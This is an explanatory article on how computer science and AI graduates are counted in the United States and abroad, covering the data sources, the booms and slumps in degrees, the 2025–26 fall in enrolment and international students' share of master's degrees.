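# Computer Science Graduates and AI Degree Programmes Around the World

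## How computer science and AI graduates are counted

Computer science (CS) is the academic field of computation and software. Artificial intelligence (AI) has historically been a branch of it, though a growing number of universities now award degrees in AI by name. Governments, universities and employers count graduates of both to judge how many people a country has to work on software and AI. As of late 2026, fewer US students are enrolling in computing, but the number of degrees awarded is near a record and new AI degrees keep appearing. The differences partly reflect real change and partly come from counting different people, so a graduate figure is hard to interpret without its year, degree level and list of included subjects.

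### From admission to degree

A bachelor's degree is the first full university degree. In the United States, it usually takes four years and about 120 credits of coursework. A master's degree follows it and typically takes one or two more years. A doctorate, which in computer science is almost always a PhD, requires original research and commonly takes five years or longer. The two-year associate's degree, which international statisticians call short-cycle tertiary education, ranks below all three.

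The label "doctor's degrees" can mislead because it covers professional doctorates as well as research ones. NCES's *Bachelor's, master's, and doctor's degrees conferred by postsecondary institutions* (2022), a table from the US government's education statistics agency, lists 194,059 doctor's degrees in all subjects for 2020–21, including those of 3,341 new veterinarians. A count of new researchers has to exclude the professional doctorates.

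Universities admit some of their applicants, and those who register count as that year's new enrolment. They remain part of total enrolment, meaning everyone registered at one time, until they finish, drop out or change subject. Only those who finish count towards degrees awarded. Many US undergraduates choose their major a year or two after arriving, so some enter the computing count only then.

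Next year's total enrolment is this year's, plus new students, minus graduates and those who leave without a degree. Enrolment and degrees can therefore move in opposite directions for years. Suppose a four-year programme with no dropouts admits 100, 120, 140 and 160 students in four successive years, and 100 a year after that. In year four it has 520 students and graduates 100. In year seven it has 460 students and graduates 160. Enrolment has fallen 12 percent while degrees have risen 60 percent, because the large class that entered in year four is graduating and the classes after it are smaller. In year eight the number of degrees falls back to 100.

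The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that computer science enrolment at four-year universities in the United States fell 11 percent between 2024 and 2025. Its degree counts stop at the 2023–24 academic year, too early to reflect that fall. Most of the bachelor's graduates in those counts started around 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

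### The US government's records

The base source for degrees awarded in the United States is the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS). The National Center for Education Statistics collects the data from every institution that takes part in federal student aid and from the military service academies, so IPEDS is close to a full census.

US universities report each degree under a code from the federal government's Classification of Instructional Programs (CIP). The first two digits give the broad family, such as 11 for computer and information sciences. The remaining digits give the specific field, such as 11.0101 for general computer and information sciences, 11.0701 for computer science and 11.0102 for artificial intelligence. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), a White House study of the supply of AI workers, counts 2,320 detailed fields in the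 classification.

Universities with nearly identical programmes can choose different codes, and a single university can spread its computing degrees over several. Georgia Tech (2024) reported 170 master's degrees under 11.0701 in its IPEDS return. Stanford HAI counted 3,394 master's graduates there in 2024, more than at any other university, by adding up every code it treats as AI software, so nearly all of them must be under other codes. Some computing graduates are outside family 11 altogether. NCES classifies management information systems, which had 8,022 bachelor's degrees in 2020–21, under business.

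Data this complete takes longer to publish. Georgia Tech's form is dated October 2024, and the academic year it covers was still the newest in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition.

*S&E graduate degrees awarded, by field* (2026), from the US science statistics agency NCSES, takes its counts of master's degrees from IPEDS but its counts of doctorates from a separate questionnaire, the Survey of Earned Doctorates. In 2021 the agency changed how that survey records fields, and it warns that figures from before and after the change may not be comparable.

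The Council of Graduate Schools (2024), an association of graduate schools, surveys applications, enrolment and degrees. Its master's enrolment figure includes students on shorter graduate certificates. The survey does not collect the citizenship of degree recipients, so its degree counts cannot show how many degrees went to international students.

### Quicker counts with narrower coverage

Figures for the current year come from the National Student Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit that gathers enrolment records directly from colleges. Its Research Center publishes first estimates for the autumn term in October and final ones in January. No source in general use is faster. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, published on October 29, 2026, already showed another double-digit fall in computing enrolment. The October figures are estimates based on a panel of colleges rather than all of them,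 and they cover the whole computer and information sciences family, which is wider than the computer science major.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* collects data directly from computing departments that grant PhDs in the United States and Canada. It includes information that IPEDS leaves out, such as where new PhDs found jobs and how many degrees a department expects to award next. The 2025 edition covers degrees and enrolment for 2024–25 and new students for 2025–26, a year ahead of the federal degree records in the 2026 AI Index.

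The survey covers only a sample of departments and schools, however. Of the 226 invited, 141 answered, all but eight of them in the United States. Only two of the 15 invited in computer engineering answered. The response rate rose from 50 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2025 because the association invited fewer departments and schools. The number of respondents fell from 157 to 141.

The Taulbee Survey deliberately excludes universities without a doctoral programme, some of them very large, so its totals are not national totals. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) ranks Western Governors University, an online institution that grants no PhDs, among the five largest US producers of computer science bachelor's graduates.

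A change in who responds can also create a false trend. Suppose three departments with 1,000, 200 and 100 students answer a survey. A year later each has grown by 10 percent, but the largest doesn't respond. The reported total falls from 1,300 to 330, and the average per department from 433 to 165. Counting only the two departments that answered both times gives 300 and then 330, the correct rise of 10 percent.

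The Computing Research Association now bases most of its trend charts on a fixed group of departments that reported both degrees and enrolment at the given level in every year from 2020 to 2025. Its tables for the latest year still include every department that responded. The two sets of figures will not match, and combining them in one series would mix changes in which departments responded with changes in degrees and enrolment.

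A fixed group has its own bias. It cannot include a department that opened in 2022, and the association suspects that large, research-heavy departments respond more regularly than others, so the trend may reflect those departments more than the field as a whole. The association publishes a comparison of the group with the full sample so that readers can judge the bias. The Clearinghouse likewise restricts its autumn estimates to colleges that reported in every year shown.

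### Counting across borders

International comparisons mostly use data from the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The OECD follows UNESCO's International Standard Classification of Education (ISCED), in which level 5 is short-cycle degrees, 6 is bachelor's, 7 is master's and 8 is doctorates. The relevant subject group, information and communication technologies (ICT), covers computers, networks, microelectronics, multimedia, software and programming, and has no separate category for AI.

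The OECD series in the 2026 AI Index ends in 2023 and leaves out much of Africa, as well as China and India, two of the most likely rivals to the United States in graduate numbers. Stanford HAI calls the United States the largest producer of ICT graduates at every level, but this ranking covers only the countries in the sample. The series counts graduates by where they studied, regardless of nationality, so an Indian student with a master's degree from Texas counts as a US graduate.

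China and India can be added from their own statistics, but only at a coarse level. The Council of Economic Advisers found that China publishes totals for "science" and "engineering" but not for narrower fields such as computer science, so it compared countries on science and engineering combined. When it tested this substitute on US data, about a third of science and engineering graduates were in fields with no relevance to AI, while fewer than 5 percent of AI-relevant graduates were outside science and engineering. The Council thought this was good enough to proceed, but it could not run the test on Chinese data, where the mix of subjects may well differ. China awarded between one and a half and two times as many science and engineering doctorates as the United States, depending on whether the US figure came from IPEDS or the OECD.

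Europe has statistics that match computer science more closely. Informatics Europe, an association of university departments and research laboratories, compiles national data on "informatics", the usual European name for the subject. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) had a separate European part covering graduates in informatics, computer science, computer engineering and information technology at all three levels. The 2025 and 2026 editions omit this part and cover Europe only through the OECD's broader ICT group. Informatics Europe covers only Europe, and it has to wait for national statistical offices to release their data and use their subject boundaries.

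### 104 graduates or 121,000

In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI counted only degrees under the AI code, 11.0102, and found 104 AI bachelor's graduates in the United States in 2023, at 19 institutions. Carnegie Mellon University had 32, Full Sail University 19, Concordia University Wisconsin 16, the University of Advancing Technology 10 and Pennsylvania State University's main campus seven.

A year later, Stanford HAI switched to a category of "AI software-related" degrees and reported 120,950 bachelor's graduates for 2024, more than 1,100 times the earlier count.

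The extra year explains almost none of the difference. Data USA's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which republishes IPEDS records, shows that private nonprofit universities were the group with the most awards under the AI code in 2024. They reported 1,026, counting all levels from certificates to doctorates. Most degrees under the code were master's degrees.

Staff at the Council of Economic Advisers changed the list of subjects. They went through the CIP codes, consulted industry experts, and chose 51 fields for the category, rating 24 as directly relevant to AI software and 27 as indirectly relevant. The direct group includes computer science, general computing, programming, information science, statistics, data science and robotics, as well as computer game programming and data processing technology. The indirect group includes most of mathematics, even topology and number theory, along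 with linguistics, bioinformatics, operations research and mathematical economics. Some of the choices are hard to defend; for example, computer software engineering is on the hardware list, and computer security is on neither list.

Ordinary computer science accounts for most of the 121,000. Stanford HAI counted 87,435 computer science bachelor's graduates in 2023, about 72 percent of the AI software total for 2024. Most of the rest comes from mathematics, statistics, data science, the remaining computing codes and growth between the two years. The four biological fields on the list add little, with a total of 565 bachelor's graduates in 2020–21, according to the NCES table.

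The count also depends on how the field is defined. National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Has Highest Increase in Bachelor's Earners* reports 112,720 graduates for the whole computer and information sciences family.

| Category of US bachelor's graduates | Year | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code (11.0102) only | 2023 | 104 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
| Computer science | 2023 | 87,435 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
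| Computer and information sciences | 2022–23 | 112,720 | National Student Clearinghouse |
| ICT, OECD definition | 2023 | 122,814 | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |
| AI software-related | 2024 | 120,950 | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |

The figures in the last two rows are close by coincidence. The ICT group excludes mathematics and linguistics, and the AI software category excludes computer security.

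Neither 104 nor 121,000 is the number of people with an AI education. The Council of Economic Advisers was counting people whom AI companies could plausibly hire and train, so it makes sense to include mathematicians, but it would be wrong to call everyone in that pool an AI graduate. *Leading the Charge*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes electrical engineering, nanotechnology and cybersecurity in one "AI-related" group, and reports that master's degrees had grown about 120 percent since 2011. The Council also used IPEDS data but combined software and hardware fields, and found 71 percent growth from 2010 to 2022.

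Counts can differ even when they use the same code. The Council counted 205 AI doctorates in 2022, while Stanford HAI lists only three universities with AI doctorates under the code in 2023, with 33 graduates in total. Neither publication includes information that would explain the difference.

Few universities use the AI code. According to Stanford HAI, it has been available since 2016, but most universities file their students under 11.0101, the general code. Much AI teaching also happens within computer science degrees, so there is no separate AI degree to report. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) found that the most common format is a concentration, a set of AI courses within an existing major. They suspect that universities prefer concentrations because a new degree can need one to two years of internal approvals. The AI code's official description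 may also discourage universities from using it. The description includes "symbolic inference, representation, and simulation" of human reasoning, cybernetics and natural language processing, but omits machine learning, which is central to most AI degrees today.

By April 2026, Muzny and colleagues had found 73 AI majors. A student who entered one of them this autumn will normally graduate in 2030 and, if the current reporting delay continues, be counted in the AI Index in 2032. If the university files the degree under 11.0101, the student will not be counted under the AI code.

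## Bachelor's degrees in the United States: record graduation and falling enrolment

US universities have already gone through two booms and two slumps in computing degrees. The longest record is the National Center for Education Statistics' *Degrees in computer and information sciences conferred by postsecondary institutions*, a federal table covering the whole family of computer and information sciences fields. It starts with 87 bachelor's degrees in 1964–65. The annual number reached 42,337 in 1985–86, fell 42 percent over the next ten years, and did not pass its old peak until 2000–01. The second boom ended at 59,488 degrees in 2003–04. The number then fell 36 percent in only five years and did not pass that peak until 2014–15.

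| Academic year | Point in the cycle | Bachelor's degrees | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 | Early growth | 2,388 | 13.6% |
| 1985–86 | First peak | 42,337 | 35.7% |
| 1995–96 | First low | 24,506 | 27.5% |
| 2003–04 | Second peak | 59,488 | 25.1% |
| 2008–09 | Second low | 37,992 | 17.8% |
| 2020–21 | Third boom | 104,874 | 21.9% |

The dot-com crash began in 2000, about four years before the second peak in degrees. The number of degrees awarded still grew by 14 percent in both 2001–02 and 2002–03 because most of the graduates had started university during the boom.

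In both earlier slumps, the number of computing degrees fell faster among women than among men. From 1985–86 to 1995–96 it fell 55 percent for women and 35 percent for men. In the second slump it fell 55 percent for women and 30 percent for men. Women's share of degrees has never returned to its 1983–84 high of 37 percent. The pattern may be starting to repeat. In the departments that the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs* follows over time, the number of women enrolled in computer science fell 6 percent in 2025, while total enrolment fell 4.1 percent.

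### The third boom

The third boom was much larger in absolute numbers. A later table from the National Center for Education Statistics lists 108,503 computing degrees in 2021–22, nearly three times the 2008–09 low. Computing's share of all US bachelor's degrees grew less between the two peaks, from 4.3 percent in 1985–86 to 5.4 percent in 2021–22, so much of the difference in their totals is due to far more Americans finishing university.

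The most widely quoted growth figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, which counted 51,696 computing bachelor's graduates in 2013–14 and 112,720 in 2022–23, a rise of 118 percent. The federal table lists 55,271 degrees for 2013–14, about 7 percent more than the Clearinghouse. The two sources nearly agree by 2021–22, so the Clearinghouse figures probably overstate the growth a little, but the number roughly doubled by either count.

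Growth in computer science degrees was already slowing before enrolment began to fall. The number awarded rose 11.5 percent in 2017–18 but only about 3.5 percent in 2021–22. The Clearinghouse found a 4.3 percent rise in 2022–23, when the number of bachelor's graduates in all subjects fell 3.0 percent.

Federal figures for later years are slow to reach published tables. The government released its fall 2024 collection, which covers degrees awarded in 2023–24, in September 2025, according to Education Research Report's *New Data Release on Postsecondary Institutions and Degrees* (2025). But the National Center for Education Statistics' *Report on the Condition of Education 2025* (2026), published the following April, has degree figures only up to 2022–23. Stanford HAI's AI software category reaches 2024 but is too broad to extend this series. The best evidence for 2025 is the Taulbee Survey,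 which shows degrees still rising fast.

### How far enrolment has fallen

Enrolment in four-year computer science programmes rose from 148,886 students in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell 11 percent to 206,442 in 2025. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports these figures from the Clearinghouse.

Many other reports give the 2025 fall as 8.1 percent, also using Clearinghouse data. Both figures are right. The 11 percent is for the computer science major, while the 8.1 percent is for all undergraduates in computer and information sciences at four-year institutions, which also includes information technology, information science and general computing. DoNews' *美国高校计算机专业选课人数二十年来首次下滑* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese news site, gives the wider counts as 659,700 and 606,100, a fall of 8.1 percent. If those numbers are correct, the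 computer science major accounts for about half of the 53,600 students lost, and enrolment in the rest of the category fell by about 6 percent. The rest includes some computer science students recorded under the general computing code.

Even in the wider category, enrolment fell enough to move computing from the fourth-largest undergraduate major to the sixth in a single year, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*.

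Computing enrolment has since fallen further. In spring 2026 it was 8.4 percent lower at four-year institutions than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). The Center's preliminary estimate for autumn 2026 is a fall of 12.4 percent at four-year institutions and 12.3 percent at two-year colleges. Undergraduate enrolment in all subjects grew 0.6 percent over the same year, and enrolment in health programmes at four-year institutions grew 6.2 percent.

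The latest autumn figure, a 12.4 percent fall in four-year computing enrolment, is preliminary. The previous autumn's estimate was revised from a 7.7 percent fall, the number quoted in *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall*, to 8.1 percent. Successive falls of 8.1 and 12.4 percent would leave enrolment about a fifth below its autumn 2024 level, and a revision of similar size would barely change that.

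Course registrations have fallen less. Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, assembled records of more than 50 million course sections and found the first drop in computer science registrations in about two decades, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. DoNews reports an average fall of 4.6 percent across 1,019 institutions in 2025–26. The fall is probably smaller partly because students majoring in other subjects also take computing courses.

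### Two answers from one survey

The overview of the Taulbee Survey for 2025 reports a 1.2 percent rise in new bachelor's students, which seems to contradict the 12.9 percent fall in new computer science majors reported in its bachelor's chapter.

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | All computing fields, departments reporting in both years | Computer science only, fixed group since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New majors | +1.2% | −12.9% |
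| Total enrolment | −3.1% | −4.1% |
| Degrees awarded | +11.9% | +12.8% |

The two columns cover different subjects and departments. The overview combines computer science with computer engineering and information programmes, and includes every department that supplied the relevant number in both 2024 and 2025. For new students, 95 departments and schools did so, and their combined intake rose from 38,837 to 39,313. In the fixed group, the number of new computer science majors fell from 23,712 to 20,664.

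If the fixed group is contained in the wider sample, new enrolment outside the group's computer science programmes rose by about 3,500, or 23 percent. Students moving from computer science into the two neighbouring fields are very unlikely to explain all of this increase. The computer engineering and information programmes that reported in 2025 had only 8,142 new students in total, so they would have had to grow by about three-quarters in a year to produce it. Some of the increase almost certainly comes from computer science departments outside the fixed group, through real growth or a change in whom they count as a new major.

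The fixed group is the better guide to the trend in computer science because it compares the same field over six years and its direction agrees with the national enrolment data. But the 12.9 percent figure covers only one set of PhD-granting departments, and others may well have fared better.

The number of degrees awarded rose in both samples. In the wider sample, it rose from 41,058 to 45,932, while total enrolment fell from 198,533 to 192,329. In the fixed group, computer science degrees reached a record 32,266, almost 50% more than in 2020. The Computing Research Association attributes the record to the large classes admitted in the early 2020s.

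Departments in the fixed group that supplied forecasts expect the number of bachelor's degrees they award to grow by 4.9 percent in the coming year, after 12.8 percent growth in 2025. Stanford, however, awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 percent, according to *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (Bensen, 2026).

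### From entrants to graduates

The delay between enrolment and degrees follows from simple arithmetic. Let E(t) be the number of students who start in the autumn of year t, and let sₖ be the share of a class who finish k years after starting. The number of graduates in year t is then

G(t) = Σₖ sₖ × E(t − k)

Each past class contributes its size multiplied by the share who finish in that particular year. Very few people complete a US bachelor's degree in under four years, so for 2030 the sum is roughly

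G(2030) = s₄E(2026) + s₅E(2025) + s₆E(2024)

Students in all three of those classes have already started their degrees. Transfers and switches of major can still change the 2030 total, but next year's school-leavers will have little effect on it.

The shares are harder to estimate than the intake. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0 percent of computer science students who started a bachelor's degree in autumn 2024 were still studying a year later. That was the lowest rate among the ten largest fields (engineering had 93.1 percent) and 1.3 percentage points below the rate for 2022 entrants. It is an upper limit on the share who stayed in computer science, because it also counts students who switched to another subject. The shares also change over time. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, completion rates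 across all subjects at four-year institutions were 6 to 7 percentage points higher for students who entered in 2015–16 than for those who entered in 2009–10.

An illustrative projection needs three assumptions:

1. Intake follows the Taulbee fixed group. Set 2020 at 100, and the index is 137 in 2024 and 119 in 2025. Even growth between 2020 and 2024 gives 108, 117 and 126 for the years between.
2. Intake falls a further 12.4 percent in 2026, the same as national computing enrolment, to 104.
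3. Of every 100 entrants, 45 finish after four years, 15 after five and five after six. The other 35 leave college or change subject.

The formula gives 73.9 for 2026 (0.45 × 117 + 0.15 × 108 + 0.05 × 100) and 71.5 for 2030 (0.45 × 104 + 0.15 × 119 + 0.05 × 137). The table scales the results so that 2026 equals 100. It also includes a second scenario with the same intake, in which every class that started in 2023 or later produces a fifth fewer graduates because more students leave computing.

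| Graduating year | Smaller intake only | Smaller intake and more leavers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 108 | 92 |
| 2028 | 117 | 95 |
| 2029 | 109 | 87 |
| 2030 | 97 | 77 |

On the first path, the number of degrees rises until 2028, when the record class that entered in 2024 graduates, then falls back to about the 2026 level by 2030. On the second path, the number peaks in 2026.

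Current enrolment helps to choose between the two paths. If 85 percent of a class is still in the major in its second year, 75 percent in its third, 70 percent in its fourth and 20 percent in a fifth, the intake above would have raised total enrolment by about 1 percent in 2025 and lowered it by about 3 percent in 2026. National enrolment actually fell by 8.1 and 12.4 percent. A smaller intake could explain those falls by itself only if the national intake fell far more steeply than the Taulbee one, by something like 40 percent in 2025 alone. The second path produces a fall of about 8 percent in each year, which matches 2025 but is still too small for 2026.

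So a good part of the decline probably comes from students who were already at university and either left computing or never declared it. The Taulbee figures make this plausible, because the fixed group awarded 32,266 computer science degrees in 2025 but never counted more than 23,712 new majors in any year from 2020. Many graduates must have joined the major after departments counted their new students, and students who have not yet committed to computing can drop it immediately.

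If the whole computing family produced 120,000 graduates in 2026 (an assumed round number), the second path would reduce that to about 93,000 in 2030, between the totals for 2018–19 and 2019–20. This fall would be smaller than either of the earlier slumps, but it would also cover a shorter period, and the number could keep falling after 2030. The exact values are unreliable because the intake figures come from PhD-granting departments and the enrolment figures from all four-year institutions.

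### Jobs and the fear of automation

AI is an obvious possible cause of the fall in enrolment, but the timing only partly fits. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and national enrolment in computer science kept rising until autumn 2024. At some colleges, interest peaked too early for ChatGPT to have had any effect. The number of computer science majors at Dartmouth College peaked at 263 in 2021 and had fallen to 212 by 2026, according to MarketWatch, while interest at Grinnell College in Iowa peaked in 2022.

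A weak job market for new graduates would be enough to cause a fall like this. In 2001, people weren't worried about automated programming, yet the number of degrees still dropped by more than a third. The market for new graduates is weak now too. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that hiring of entry-level software developers has cooled and job postings have dropped alongside the fall in enrolment. Mehran Sahami, who chairs computer science at Stanford, attributed last year's roughly 10 percent fall in enrolment in the major to large layoffs at technology companies and the belief that AI will write more of the code.

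The best-known work on young workers is *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (August 2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They did not find displacement across the whole workforce, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The study compares occupations rather than degrees, so it does not measure how many computer science graduates are out of work.

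There is little direct evidence on what school pupils think. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) includes a survey of 80 high-school students in the Netherlands about whether generative AI had changed their thinking on a computing degree. Of these, 79 percent said it had made no difference, 11 percent reported a positive influence and 10 percent a negative one. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fear of automation is reducing enrolment, because the sample was small and Dutch, and all the students had already chosen an optional informatics course, which filters out the people most likely to have been put off. More than a quarter had considered computing and dropped the idea, so something was discouraging them even if most did not blame AI.

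Fewer American pupils are choosing computer science before they reach university. According to the newsletter Tech Unpacked, the number taking Advanced Placement Computer Science A, a college-level school course in Java programming, fell about 17 percent between 2024 and 2026. The number taking the broader Computer Science Principles exam, which requires no Java, fell about 7 percent, from 175,261 to roughly 163,000. The numbers taking biology, chemistry and introductory physics all grew by double-digit percentages, so pupils are turning away from programming in particular rather than from science. They may expect AI to do the programming, or they may know computer science graduates who could not find jobs.

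Enrolment data probably cannot separate the two explanations. If employers hire fewer junior programmers because AI does some of their work, then the poor job market is itself an effect of automation. Light treats the drop in course registrations as a warning sign and not as proof that AI caused it, which seems right. The weak market for first jobs is the better-supported explanation, since it has a precedent and students can see it directly, but enrolment figures cannot show how much of that weakness is due to AI.

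Visa problems can explain little of the fall in bachelor's enrolment, although they matter a great deal for master's programmes. Nonresident students made up 13 percent of computer science bachelor's enrolment in the 2025 Taulbee Survey. Their number would have had to fall by nearly a third to cause a 4.1 percent drop in total enrolment.

### Admission limits and the University of Michigan

A department that turns students away can shrink or stop growing regardless of demand, and departments were under pressure to do so. In 2025, the median department in the Taulbee Survey had about 34 bachelor's students for every tenure-track faculty member. The ratio was 41 at public universities and 23 at private ones.

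The University of Michigan had one of the biggest booms. MarketWatch reports that its number of declared computer science majors rose from 748 in autumn 2013 to 2,503 in autumn 2023, when computer science was the most popular undergraduate major on the Ann Arbor campus. In the winter term of 2024, nearly 1,200 students took EECS 280, a course that most majors need. A student who worked as an instructional aide that year recalled that each request for help was limited to five minutes, with a hundred others waiting.

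MarketWatch now reports that enrolment in the major has fallen 48 percent. If the fall is measured from the 2023 peak, about 1,300 students would remain, some 75 percent more than in 2013. *Michigan public universities lost over 5,000 students in fall 2026* (Spitalniak, 2026) lists the university as one of three among the state's 15 public universities where total enrolment did not decline this autumn.

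But Michigan also changed its admission rules. Students who entered before autumn 2023 could generally declare the major once they had met a grade requirement in the introductory courses. Those who entered later have had to be admitted to the major, usually when they first apply to the university, and places are limited for students who decide afterwards. By autumn 2026 nearly every undergraduate had entered under the new rules.

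That makes the 48 percent figure hard to interpret. A limit on places would cut the number of majors class by class over about three years, even if student demand had not changed. The number of applicants for each place would help show the cause. If applications stayed high while places fell, the limit caused most of the decline. If applications also fell, students were losing interest and the limit may no longer matter much. The enrolment total is consistent with both explanations, so Michigan's figure, though the most striking, is poor evidence that demand has collapsed.

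Something similar seems to have happened at Berkeley. California Magazine, the university's alumni association magazine, attributes the fall in computer science enrolment there to a constraint on supply rather than a loss of interest.

Enrolment limits cannot explain the national fall. Most two-year colleges admit nearly everyone who applies, and their computing enrolment fell 12.3 percent this autumn, almost exactly as much as at four-year institutions. Limits may even have hidden the start of the decline, because a department that has been turning students away can stay full while demand falls. At Williams College in Massachusetts, registrations in computer science courses fell from 881 in 2024 to 645 in 2026. The chair, Mark Hopkins, welcomed the fall because the department no longer had to drop large numbers of students from its introductory courses, as it had over the past decade. Enrolment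 figures had not included those dropped students, so they did not capture all of the lost demand.

Enrolment in smaller programmes shows student demand more clearly. The number of majors at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville grew for nine years, reaching 672 in 2024, and then fell 17 percent in one year. Carleton College, a liberal arts college in Minnesota, has 73 computer science majors in its senior class and 34 in its junior class, so it will have about half as many computer science graduates next year.

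### Where the students went

Some students who would once have chosen computer science are surely choosing a closely related subject instead. It is unclear how many, because national enrolment totals show the number of students in each subject but do not track individuals from one subject to another.

A student who chooses an AI major over computer science is left out of the narrower count, which fell 11 percent, but stays in the wider one if the university uses the AI code. The same is true of a student who chooses information science. Switching between majors within the family therefore cannot explain an 8 or 12 percent fall in the family as a whole. The Clearinghouse also found declines in nearly every major group within the family in spring 2026.

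A more plausible explanation for the fall is that students are choosing fields outside the computer science family. Data science and engineering are both classified outside that family, and engineering enrolment grew significantly in spring 2026. The growth in engineering and health is consistent with students looking for a safer career, but it might come from students who would not have chosen computer science anyway.

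The number of computer science majors across the University of California's campuses fell 6 percent in 2025 to 12,652, about the same as in 2021, according to Government Technology. San Diego was the only campus without a decline and the only one that had launched an AI major. The AI major may have helped, but with a single campus, any other local difference in admissions or reputation would explain the result equally well.

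Other students are taking AI courses without majoring in computer science. Northwestern University's computer science department doubled its staff during the boom and now has fewer incoming majors. Its chair, Samir Khuller, is still trying to hire three more professors because students from other subjects want courses on AI. Northwestern already has a popular AI minor and is adding a major. Virginia Commonwealth University has started an AI minor for students outside computer science, including a psychology student with no coding background. These students will not be counted as computer science graduates, so the graduate figures omit some people with AI training, though a minor provides much less preparation than a doctoral programme would expect.

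Some departments cannot refill their classrooms this way. Faculty at several institutions told MarketWatch that they rushed to hire when interest peaked around 2023 and now have too many instructors. Departments can let temporary teachers go when their contracts end, but Brian Rosenberg, a former president of Macalester College, pointed out that tenured professors cannot easily move to another subject.

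The same slowness affects students, who choose a subject based on the job market when they enter and may graduate into a different one. The smallest graduating class of the 2000s slump finished in 2009, shortly before computer science became one of the country's most sought-after majors. Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University, a small for-profit college in Salt Lake City, expects a repeat, with falling enrolment and renewed demand for technical staff eventually creating a shortage of graduates. Reed has a commercial interest in this prediction. Neumont renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and returned to its old name in 2025. A shortage would also require employers to want junior programmers again, and they can now give work to AI agents, which was not an option in 2009.

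## Master's degrees and their dependence on international students

Many people take a computing master's to get a better first job than they could with a bachelor's degree. Some use it to switch from another field, such as mechanical engineering or economics, and others to prepare for a doctorate. A US degree also gives students from abroad a way into the US labour market. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets recent international graduates work in the country for up to a year, and for another 24 months if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Those who want to stay longer usually need an H-1B, an employer-sponsored visa for skilled workers.

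Master's students mostly pay their own way, while US universities commonly give doctoral students a stipend. Scott Fleming, Virginia's higher-education director, told state legislators that international students "tend to be full freight", meaning they pay full price (WHRO, 2026). Parents fully fund more than half of international students in the United States, according to The Independent.

A department can expand a master's programme quickly because most of the students pay tuition and take courses, so it doesn't need a research grant or a supervisor for every new place. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 Taulbee Survey, the median department had only about five to seven master's students for each tenure-track faculty member, compared with about 34 bachelor's students. The degree is also short, so a rise or fall in intake changes the size of the graduating class within two years.

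### Two-thirds of the graduates are nonresident

Stanford HAI counted 94,920 US master's graduates in its broad AI software-related category in 2024, up 82 percent from 2022 and 17 percent from 2023. These increases imply about 52,000 graduates in 2022 and 81,000 in 2023, so growth slowed sharply in 2024.

Nonresident students earned 67 percent of the master's degrees in this category in 2024, with roughly 64,000 nonresident graduates and 31,000 residents. They earned only 11 percent of the bachelor's degrees.

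For computer science alone, the share is probably a little lower. *Staying Competitive*, by NCWIT, a US organisation that promotes wider participation in computing, puts it at 60 percent for 2022–23. The Taulbee Survey reports 59.9 percent for 2025, or 65 percent excluding graduates whose residency is unknown. A study by the marketing agency Validated Insights, covered in The PIE News' *US international master’s enrolments to fall by 15%* (2026), gives a much higher figure of 77 percent.

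Few of the universities that award the most master's degrees also award the most doctorates. Of Stanford HAI's top ten for AI software master's degrees, only Georgia Tech and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign are also in the top ten for doctorates. Trine University, a private university in Indiana, awarded 2,114 of these master's degrees in 2024, more than Illinois, Northeastern or the University of Southern California.

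### Enrolment fell much faster than degrees

The Taulbee Survey shows that the boom ended abruptly in departments that grant PhDs. The wider sample in the table comes from the Computing Research Association's overview, and the fixed group consists of 91 departments and schools that reported every year from 2020.

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | All computing fields, departments reporting in both years | Computer science only, fixed group since 2020 |
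|---|---|---|
| New master's students | −15.0% (22,681 to 19,282) | −10.3% |
| Total enrolment | −24.9% (59,107 to 44,363) | −26.2% (35,735 to 26,367) |
| Degrees awarded | −4.4% (28,784 to 27,515) | −2.8% (to 16,001) |

The number of degrees awarded has hardly changed yet. New enrolment in the fixed group peaked in 2022 and degrees awarded peaked in 2024, as expected for a two-year degree.

Total enrolment fell by a quarter, much more than the intake did, and this is harder to explain. In the wider sample, graduates in 2025 outnumbered new students by about 8,200, which would explain a little over half of the loss of 14,700 students. That share is probably an overestimate, because 121 departments and schools reported degrees and only 110 reported new students. The remaining students must have left without a degree, or some departments must have changed whom they count. The Computing Research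 Association suggests a combination of smaller intakes, the graduation of the very large classes of 2021 and 2022, and visa problems.

In the same survey report, the association calls tighter student visas, rather than weaker interest among Americans, the most plausible cause of the decline. The enrolment figures are consistent with this. Nonresident students made up 53 percent of computer science master's enrolment among all respondents in 2025. If the fixed group has the same share and every student it lost was nonresident, the nonresident share a year earlier was 65 percent, a believable figure. But the number of nonresident students would then have fallen 40 percent in one year, nearly twice the national fall for international master's students in all fields. Either computing lost an unusually large share of its international students or some Americans left too.

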